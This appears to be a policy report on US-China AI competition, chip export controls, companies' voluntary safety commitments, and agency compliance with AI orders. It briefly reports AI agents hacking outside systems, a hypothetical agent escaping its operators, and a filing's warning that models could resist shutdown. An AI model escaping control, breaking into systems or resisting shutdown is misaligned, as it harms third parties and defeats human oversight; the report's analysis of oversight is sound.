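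Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site, because nobody outside Huawei can count the chips there. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that researchers measured the cooling equipment and calculated how much heat it could remove, then inferred how much electricity the site could use. The cooling on four buildings, one of them not yet operating, pointed to 286 megawatts. Two checks gave broadly similar figures, since the site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230. The researchers then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips the site contained, probably the least certain step. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

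Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. It has 123,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of Colossus 2, and may be used by TikTok's owner ByteDance. Epoch expects the site to triple in size by late 2027.

China's total computing power is harder to estimate. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and reaches about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A ChinaTalk colleague started from the AI services that people in China use and reached 2.8 million. The close match depends on the second estimate's assumption that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million. Even the highest of these figures is only a quarter of the computing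 power Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026.

China's main advantage is electricity. The country generates about twice as much as the United States, though industry uses almost two-thirds of it, as Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, expects energy to decide the contest, because China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. But power only helps developers who have chips to run on it, and Heffernan estimates that Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

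Chinese chips also need more power for the same work. Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so a Chinese data centre does about 40 percent as much computing as an American one with the same power supply. Heffernan's argument would be stronger if American companies had chips they lacked the power to run. Morgan Stanley, which Heffernan cites, expects American data centres to be 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

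### Being ahead in use

People who disagree about who is ahead are often measuring different things. Someone worried about a sudden breakthrough cares most about who has the best model. Total computing power determines how many experiments developers can run and how many customers they can serve. Armed forces need models that work in their own systems, and a six-month-old model that soldiers already use may be worth more than a newer one awaiting clearance. No public index measures military use. The nearest evidence is the American and British test of Kimi K3, which found that the model was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks.

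China does best on adoption, because its developers release strong open-weight models. In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began investigating American firms that use them. They wrote to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and to Airbnb, which had said it relied on Alibaba's Qwen because the model was "fast and cheap". The chairmen wrote that such firms were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state" (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). In July they sent similar questions to DoorDash (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks*, 2026).

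The chairmen published their report on 20 November. They found that both start-ups and large companies were choosing Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They warned that removing the models later would take years. They want the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models. The report has no legal force, so Airbnb can keep using Qwen.

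A few well-known companies using Chinese models do not show how common the practice is. Downloading a Chinese model also creates less dependence than using a Chinese cloud service, because the developer cannot switch off a copy that an American company has downloaded. The model could still have hidden weaknesses or political bias. Many businesses accept that risk. Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, said there were "no disadvantages" to training the company's specialised models with Chinese open-source AI, according to The News' *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

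Qian argues that people combine adoption, electricity, talent and data into one vague worry about China, although most of these have little effect on who builds the best model. On talent, for example, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Qian also asked people in Washington how big a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The answer depends on how much danger people see in a smaller lead, so better measurements would not settle the question.

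In July 2025, Trump issued executive order 14320 to encourage other countries to adopt the "American AI technology stack". He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme and invite groups of companies to propose complete packages, from chips and data storage to models and applications. Groups that officials select get priority for federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Applying is voluntary, and applicants must still comply with export controls.

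### Export controls and their penalties

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress authorised the president to restrict exports, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the rules. The president therefore acts with Congress's express support, the situation in which Justice Jackson considered presidential power strongest. The act also exempts the rules from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so companies have few ways to challenge them in court.

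Someone who wilfully exports a controlled chip without the required licence can face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for each violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also ban offenders from exporting and impose civil fines without proving intent. The maximum civil fine is more than $300,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. In July 2025 the software company Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university.

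A developer that stays out of the voluntary testing framework in order 14409 faces no such penalty. The export rules can apply to models too, as Anthropic learned in June 2026, but they control who receives a model and do not require anyone to test it.

The main chip rules date from 7 October 2022, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced ones. It planned to refuse most applications. The rules also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and they barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without permission.

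Nvidia designed products to fit each version of the limits. The 2022 rules applied to chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia cut the data rate of its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-rate test, and Nvidia produced the H20, which computed slowly enough to pass. In December 2024 the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors.

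Biden's administration went further in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close partners were largely exempt, most other countries could buy only a limited number of chips, and China remained excluded. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Although the rule was binding, Trump's administration undid it as quickly as a president can revoke an executive order. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Trump's officials thought it burdensome and insulting to friendly countries.

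### Permission to sell

Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In April 2025 his administration began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but in July it said it would grant them, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received 25 percent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 act forbids fees for licence applications, so the administration instead charges a 25 percent import duty when chips bound for China enter the United States for testing.

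The bureau's rule of January 2026 ended the near-automatic refusal of licences for the H200 and similar chips. Officials now consider each application, and sales to China cannot exceed half the volume sold to American customers. In May, Washington reportedly cleared roughly ten major Chinese firms to buy the H200, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan*. But Beijing can refuse to let its companies buy. Chinese regulators have told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market.

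The United States tightened its policy again on 16 November 2026, requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil so that Chinese firms cannot use them in data centres there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Trump also suggested that week that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Chinese companies planning data centres and American companies planning sales can't tell from the rule and this remark what the rules will be in 2028.

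### Whether the controls slow China down

The best evidence that the controls work is the limits on what Chinese factories can make. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Epoch expects this to leave SMIC's transistors about half as dense as those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for the rest of the decade. Memory is a tighter limit now. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

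Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for weak chips by linking many more of them together, since it has plenty of energy. Huawei does this well, with systems that connect 384 chips, but Huawei makes only about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia. Huang has also claimed that China makes 60 percent of the world's "mainstream chips", but that figure probably includes processors for cars and washing machines, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*.

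Large sales of American chips would make more difference. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so selling China three million would slightly more than double the total ChinaTalk estimated for the country.

The Institute for Progress estimated that a 16-fold American advantage in training computing would produce a 13-month lead in models, which works out to about three months for each doubling. But the institute thinks that Chinese developers recover half the lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. By a rough calculation, if the H200s doubled the computing available to Chinese developers and distillation continued, the American lead would shrink from 6.5 months to about 5. Ending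 distillation without selling the chips would double the lead to 13 months.

These figures depend on a simple model, and nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation takes place. They still suggest that chip controls leave a large gap in the policy, because such controls cannot stop someone from asking an American model questions over the internet. In April the White House described Chinese distillation as a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign, and in July its science adviser said that Moonshot AI might have run a covert platform for it. China's embassy called the accusations against the company unfounded.

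Critics believe the chip controls have also helped Huawei by giving it customers who cannot buy from Nvidia. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) says chip controls were absent from the May summit partly because Beijing is increasingly confident in its own industry. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the chip shortage pushed China towards cheap open-weight models and wide deployment. If so, the controls contributed to the trend that worries the House chairmen.

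The claim about self-reliance is partly true, but China's industrial plan Made in China 2025, published in 2015, had already set targets for domestic chips seven years before the American rules. Chinese developers still have reasons to want foreign chips, because domestic ones run on software that is "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

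The controls have probably reduced China's computing power substantially and will continue to do so until about 2030. After that, much depends on whether Chinese companies learn to make the machines and memory they lack. The most confident claims on each side deserve less weight because Anthropic, which calls the controls "incredibly successful", competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia loses sales because of the controls.

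### China's draft controls

China may soon restrict exports of its own AI. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would have a simpler licensing process. Until the list is final, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

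The draft would bind Chinese exporters, much as the American rules bind Nvidia. An American company could keep a Qwen model it had already downloaded, but the Chinese government could decide whether it could have the next one. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. A strict final version would slow the spread of Chinese models abroad, so China has a reason to apply the rules lightly.

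### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After the May meeting in Beijing, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government had not announced any such agreement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* shortly afterwards.

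At the September meeting in Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump ruled out any slowdown and said he did not want to share technology with a country that was behind.

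*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported a speech in which Bessent said the dialogue now existed. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The United States does not require its own developers to undergo this kind of testing.

Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is weaker, saying only that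 Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these statements includes a penalty. Trump and Xi should have another chance to add detail at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

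The incident channel is the most practical result. One government might use it to warn the other that an AI agent had escaped its operators and was breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most the two countries can agree to, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. But he also thinks talks could help each government understand the risks.

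In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, says each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. California already requires frontier developers to report critical incidents to the state, but the FRONTIER Act, which would create a national requirement, is still a bill. Without it, American officials might have to rely on companies to voluntarily report accidents that the US had promised to tell Beijing about.

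## Whether developers keep voluntary commitments

Sixteen AI companies made eight safety promises to President Biden between July 2023 and July 2024. Researchers have graded how well companies kept these promises and found a mixed record, though the grades depend on what each company chose to publish about itself. Six companies signed a shorter set with President Trump in September 2026, and those promises are too new to grade.

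### The eight promises to Biden

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the promises first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Under the text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

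1. test models for dangers before major public releases, using both staff and outside experts;
2. share information about dangers, and about attempts to defeat safeguards, with governments and other companies;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
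6. publish a report on each significant new model, including its limitations and the results of safety tests;
7. give priority to research on harm to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The promises that mention particular models cover only new and stronger ones. In July 2023, these were models more powerful than any already released, so a company could build a model as powerful as GPT-4 without having promised to test it. In September, signatories instead agreed to compare new models with their own best model, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). This covered companies that were behind the leaders, but still left out new models weaker than their maker's best. The September text also weakened the testing promise, because companies had to consider the listed dangers only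 "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

Biden's officials called the voluntary commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". They appointed nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking a commitment. Apart from the model reports, companies did not have to publish evidence that they had complied.

The companies said they intended to keep their voluntary commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Congress has passed no such regulations, and Trump's revocation of Biden's order on AI did not cancel the commitments. But when a reporter asked the 16 companies after the 2024 election, only some said they would continue, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection said its commitments remained. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

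### Scoring the companies

The most detailed assessment is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned each of 30 phrases from the promises into a pass-or-fail test. The seventh promise, for example, became four tests, including whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams and whether it protected children. They then searched each company's own public documents up to 31 December 2024, partly with an AI search tool. Two researchers separately scored every company on every test. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

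The average company passed 53 percent of the tests. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

These averages are slightly inflated. Companies scored highest on watermarking, at 92 percent, but those that made no audio or image models passed its four tests automatically. Without those tests, the overall average would be about 47 percent.

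All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. They scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this promise, 17 and 23 percent, because Palantir has a zero in one count and full marks in the other. Rewarding outsiders who find flaws scored second lowest, at 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the test on sharing private information with the government, through their agreements with what is now CAISI. No company passed the test on helping citizens understand the technology.

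A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise, though it may have done so. For example, a company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to publish its methods. A pass can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also undermined them. Meta passed the test on protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Since every test is pass or fail, brief safety testing could earn as much credit as thorough testing.

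It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, compared with 45 percent for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices already fitted the promises better. Settling the question would require a record of what each company was doing before it signed.

The evidence also ends before the breaches by AI agents in 2026. OpenAI was one of 14 companies that failed the test on empowering trust and safety teams. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The newspaper report is not an audit, but a company is unlikely to publish this kind of information about itself,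 so researchers who rely on company documents will tend to miss it.

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic's safety policy, which was not part of its promises to Biden, sets levels of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. In September 2023 the company said it would define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards. By then its policy gave broad thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to its published revisions, which nobody outside the company had the power to block.

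### What six companies promised Trump

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, came to the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both made the promises to Biden.

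Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, in which each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
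2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", as Basu reports.

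The table compares the Accord with the promises to Biden. The scores are the averages that Wang and colleagues calculated for all 16 companies.

| Promise to Biden | Average score | Nearest term in the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | 35% | Monitoring during training and deployment, and an outside assessment of the controls |
| Share information on dangers | 53% | Regular meetings between the companies to set standards |
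| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | None |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% | None |
| Mark AI-generated content | 92% | None |
| Publish reports on new models | 64% | None; the auditor reports to the board committee |
| Research harm to society | 55% | None |
| Help solve society's greatest problems | 35% | None |

The Accord is narrower, but it is stronger on one important point. The companies promised Biden that they would test major public releases, which left out models used only internally. The Accord also covers training, and it directly addresses models that break into other systems. The board committee is new too. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that companies have large financial incentives to release a model quickly, and that the committee gives directors a way to hear about unresolved risks.

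In 2023 the companies promised to have outside experts help test their models. Under the Accord, an outside auditor instead assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but a control can operate as intended and still be too weak. The Accord also does not address the theft of model weights, even though protecting American inventions from theft is one of Trump's stated aims in order 14409.

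Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them and allow the public to check them. The Accord suits its signatories better than the 2023 text did, since most of them build frontier models. It does much worse on public checking, because it does not require anyone to publish the audits and sets no standard for auditors' independence or testing methods. It also puts no agency in charge. Biden's officials wrote that managing AI's risks would require new laws, whereas the Accord says only that "over time, it may make sense to codify" its steps.

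Some precision came later. On 3 December 2026 the companies met members of Trump's AI task force and agreed to several dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA:

- By 31 December 2026, they will form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

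The promises to Biden had no such dates, so this is progress. But the auditors could start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and no milestone sets a date for finishing an audit. The promise about the board committee is also weaker than the one about the auditor, because a company that fails to hold the meeting can say that it tried.

### How a promise acquires legal force

Nobody can sue a company simply for breaking the Accord, so its legal force depends on the indirect routes Arnold & Porter identified: deception law, contracts, investor disclosure and the standard of reasonable care.

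The most useful comparison is a lawsuit over deceptive advertising. Anthropic advertised two Claude subscriptions, at $100 and $200 a month, as giving five and 20 times the usage of a cheaper plan. Subscribers sued because those multiples applied to a five-hour session. They said the weekly limits for one model were only about 3.5 and six times higher, according to Playtech's *Anthropic, dată în judecată pentru că și-ar fi indus în eroare abonații*. On 6 November 2026, Alex Tse, a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco, allowed claims of false advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract to continue. Tse found the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* (Atkins, 2026). The ruling does not establish that Anthropic broke the law.

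A safety promise would be harder to enforce in this way. A court can check a number like "twenty times more usage", but a judge might dismiss "robust internal controls" as sales talk. A subscriber would also have to show that the promise influenced the purchase. And a plaintiff usually has to prove that the company never meant to keep its promise, because failing to keep it later does not make it a lie.

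The December milestones could make such a case easier. If a company announces on 31 December that it has hired an independent auditor when it has not, the announcement is false when the company makes it. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, could treat it as deception.

Contracts are a more reliable route because the customer can choose the wording. A bank that buys a developer's model could require a yearly outside audit and the right to cancel if the developer stops the audits. The developer would then have a legal duty to be audited, but only to that customer. Large customers have the bargaining power to demand this, while someone with a $20 subscription does not.

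Investors can sue over false statements that matter to the value of their shares. This already applies to Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, and now to Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026. But companies can protect themselves by warning investors in advance. Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its 335-page IPO filing to risks, and warned that its models could "resist shutdown" and that new ones might arrive too fast for it to evaluate properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The blogger thezvi concludes from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does. An investor who had read all this would struggle to claim that Anthropic had promised more caution.

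The standard of reasonable care matters after someone has been harmed. In a negligence case, a court asks what a careful company would have done, and common industry practice is evidence of that. If all six signatories hire outside auditors, a victim could argue that a developer without one was careless.

However, following the Accord would not guarantee a successful defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could likewise decide that all six signatories had done too little.

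*November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes seven product liability suits that victims and their families have brought against OpenAI over psychological harm they blame on ChatGPT. The Accord is unlikely to help them much, because the dangers it names are cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking.

### Competitors who agree on safety

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, because competitors who agree to limit what they sell may break the law even if they mean well.

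Four paying subscribers filed such a case, an antitrust class action, in California on 18 September 2026, before the Accord existed. Amodei had published an essay on 12 September urging developers to cooperate in slowing the most advanced work, and according to the subscribers, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day. The subscribers argue that a joint slowdown would give them less for their money, and that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

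The subscribers have a strong precedent. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the justices held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The subscribers still have to prove that the four companies made an agreement, and public statements of support for an essay may not be enough.

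Most of the Accord should be easier to defend. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint technical standard against its effect on competition, and a shared test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon leaves companies free to compete on price and quality. A rule that nobody releases a model until every signatory has passed the test would be much riskier legally. Companies may therefore avoid the agreements that would do most to stop them from racing each other.

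Trump's signature does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The Defense Production Act contains something close to one, a defence against antitrust claims for companies that act under a voluntary agreement the government has formally approved. The attorney general must first find that no agreement with less effect on competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials could use this procedure if they want the signatories to agree on more than test methods.

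### What would show that the Accord changed conduct

Announcements that companies have met the December and January milestones will be weak evidence, because many developers already had internal safety teams and could meet part of their commitment by renaming them. A better start would be for each signatory to publish a list of the controls it had when it signed on 29 September 2026 and the changes it has made since.

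Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the Accord, could serve as a comparison. If the six signatories hire auditors and set up board committees in early 2027 and these two do not, the Accord is a plausible reason. If all eight do so, the cause may be customers or state law, since Illinois has made safety audits compulsory.

The terms of the audits will matter more than their number. An auditor who can examine unreleased models and interview staff is more likely to find serious problems than one who only reads the company's documents. The companies could publish the auditor's name, fee and level of access without revealing anything useful to an attacker. They could also publish how many problems the auditor found and how many the company had fixed six months later.

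Outsiders cannot tell from the number of known break-ins alone whether a company is getting better at preventing them. They also need to know how much work the company's agents did and how it looked for break-ins. Suppose the agents do ten times as much work in 2027 as in 2026, and known break-ins rise from 20 to 40. The number has doubled, but the rate has fallen by 80 percent. If the company also got better at detecting break-ins, the real fall is larger.

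The most convincing evidence that a developer keeps its commitments would be a decision that cost it money. For example, a board committee might delay a profitable model because the auditor had found a fault, while a competitor outside the Accord released a model with a similar fault. The Accord does not require anyone to disclose such a decision, so outsiders would learn of it only if the company, the auditor or an employee told them.

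## Whether federal agencies carry out presidential orders on AI

Federal agencies, unlike AI developers, must follow a president's instructions if they are lawful and Congress has funded them, but agencies' record on AI is mixed. In 2022 researchers could confirm that agencies had done only about a quarter of what Trump's first-term orders and a related statute required. Auditors reported much better results under Biden's order 14110, but they checked only a few clearly defined tasks. An agency that misses a deadline usually faces only criticism, because outsiders cannot sue over it and the president who set the deadline may have left office.

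### Checking 45 requirements

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) is the fullest study of the early directives. It covers order 13859 on AI leadership, order 13960 on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Trump signed order 13960 in December 2020, telling civilian agencies to follow nine principles when using AI, such as accuracy and transparency, and to publish lists of their AI uses.

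The researchers counted each command in the texts, such as "shall publish" or "shall review", as a separate requirement, and found 45. In October and November 2022 they searched public documents for evidence that agencies had complied. Where a task was vague, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

| Document | Requirements | Confirmed done | Not done by the deadline | Could not be confirmed |
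|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Order 13960 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 7 (16%) | 26 (58%) |

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages in the study. In one place the study gives the number of completed requirements as 11, but only 12 matches the 27 percent it reports.

Agencies may have met some or all of the 26 requirements that the study could not confirm. Order 13960, for example, told agencies to take part in groups that coordinate policy across government, and officials could attend every meeting without leaving a public record. The completion rate could therefore be anywhere from 27 percent, if agencies met none of the 26, to 84 percent, if they met them all. This makes the study better evidence of how little the public could check than of how little agencies did. The evidence that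 agencies missed seven other requirements is stronger.

Agencies did worst on the statute, missing all four of its deadlines. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was supposed to issue guidance by October 2021 on buying and using AI, and agencies were supposed to publish plans for following it six months later. Without the guidance, they had nothing to base their plans on. Six requirements are too few to prove much, but they suggest that agencies may not obey Congress more promptly than they obey the president.

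Completed work was often late too. OMB issued a memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI about 16 months after the deadline in order 13859, and a report to the president on cloud computing was about as late.

### Plans and inventories

Lawrence and colleagues also examined two tasks that many agencies shared. Order 13859 required agencies with power to regulate AI to publish plans describing that power and any rules they intended to make. The plans were due in May 2021. By November 2022, five of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan had done so. The health department's plan listed 11 statutes the department could use to regulate AI and four actions it intended to take. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan, which technically met the requirement.

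The researchers had to say "probably" because nobody had published a list of the agencies the order covered. They asked a member of the White House committee responsible for deciding this and got no answer. An agency that had published nothing could therefore argue that the order did not apply to it.

The second task was the inventory of AI uses under order 13960, which agencies had to post by March 2022:

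| Group | Agencies | No inventory by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All that might be covered | 220 | 168 (76%) |
| More than 400 employees | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Already known to use AI | 49 | 23 (47%) |

The last row is the fairest test. An agency that used no AI had nothing to list, and the order did not specify whether it had to post an empty inventory. But an earlier survey had found that the agencies in the last row were using AI, and almost half of them still had no inventory.

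Some published inventories left out important systems. Homeland Security's inventory omitted the facial recognition system that one of its agencies, Customs and Border Protection, uses to check travellers, even though the agency had a public website and six privacy assessments about it. The housing department reported no AI, although the earlier survey had found some there.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found similar problems a year later. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 20 of 23 large civilian agencies reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, about 200 of them in operation. Only five of the 20 inventories were complete. The other 15 had missing or inaccurate entries, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Ten of the 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that GAO checked,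 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, but it cannot force an agency to accept them. It recommended that the White House science office tell agencies which of them had to write regulatory plans, a question the researchers had been unable to get answered. The science office disagreed, and by July 2024 it had not reported any progress. The federal personnel office was more responsive, and in February 2024 it published a list of programmes through which staff with AI skills could move between agencies, as order 13960 had required.

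### Better results under Biden's order

Order 14110 gave agencies far more to do. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* introduced a public tracker that divided the order into 150 requirements, while GAO counted "more than 100". The totals differ because one sentence can contain several instructions.

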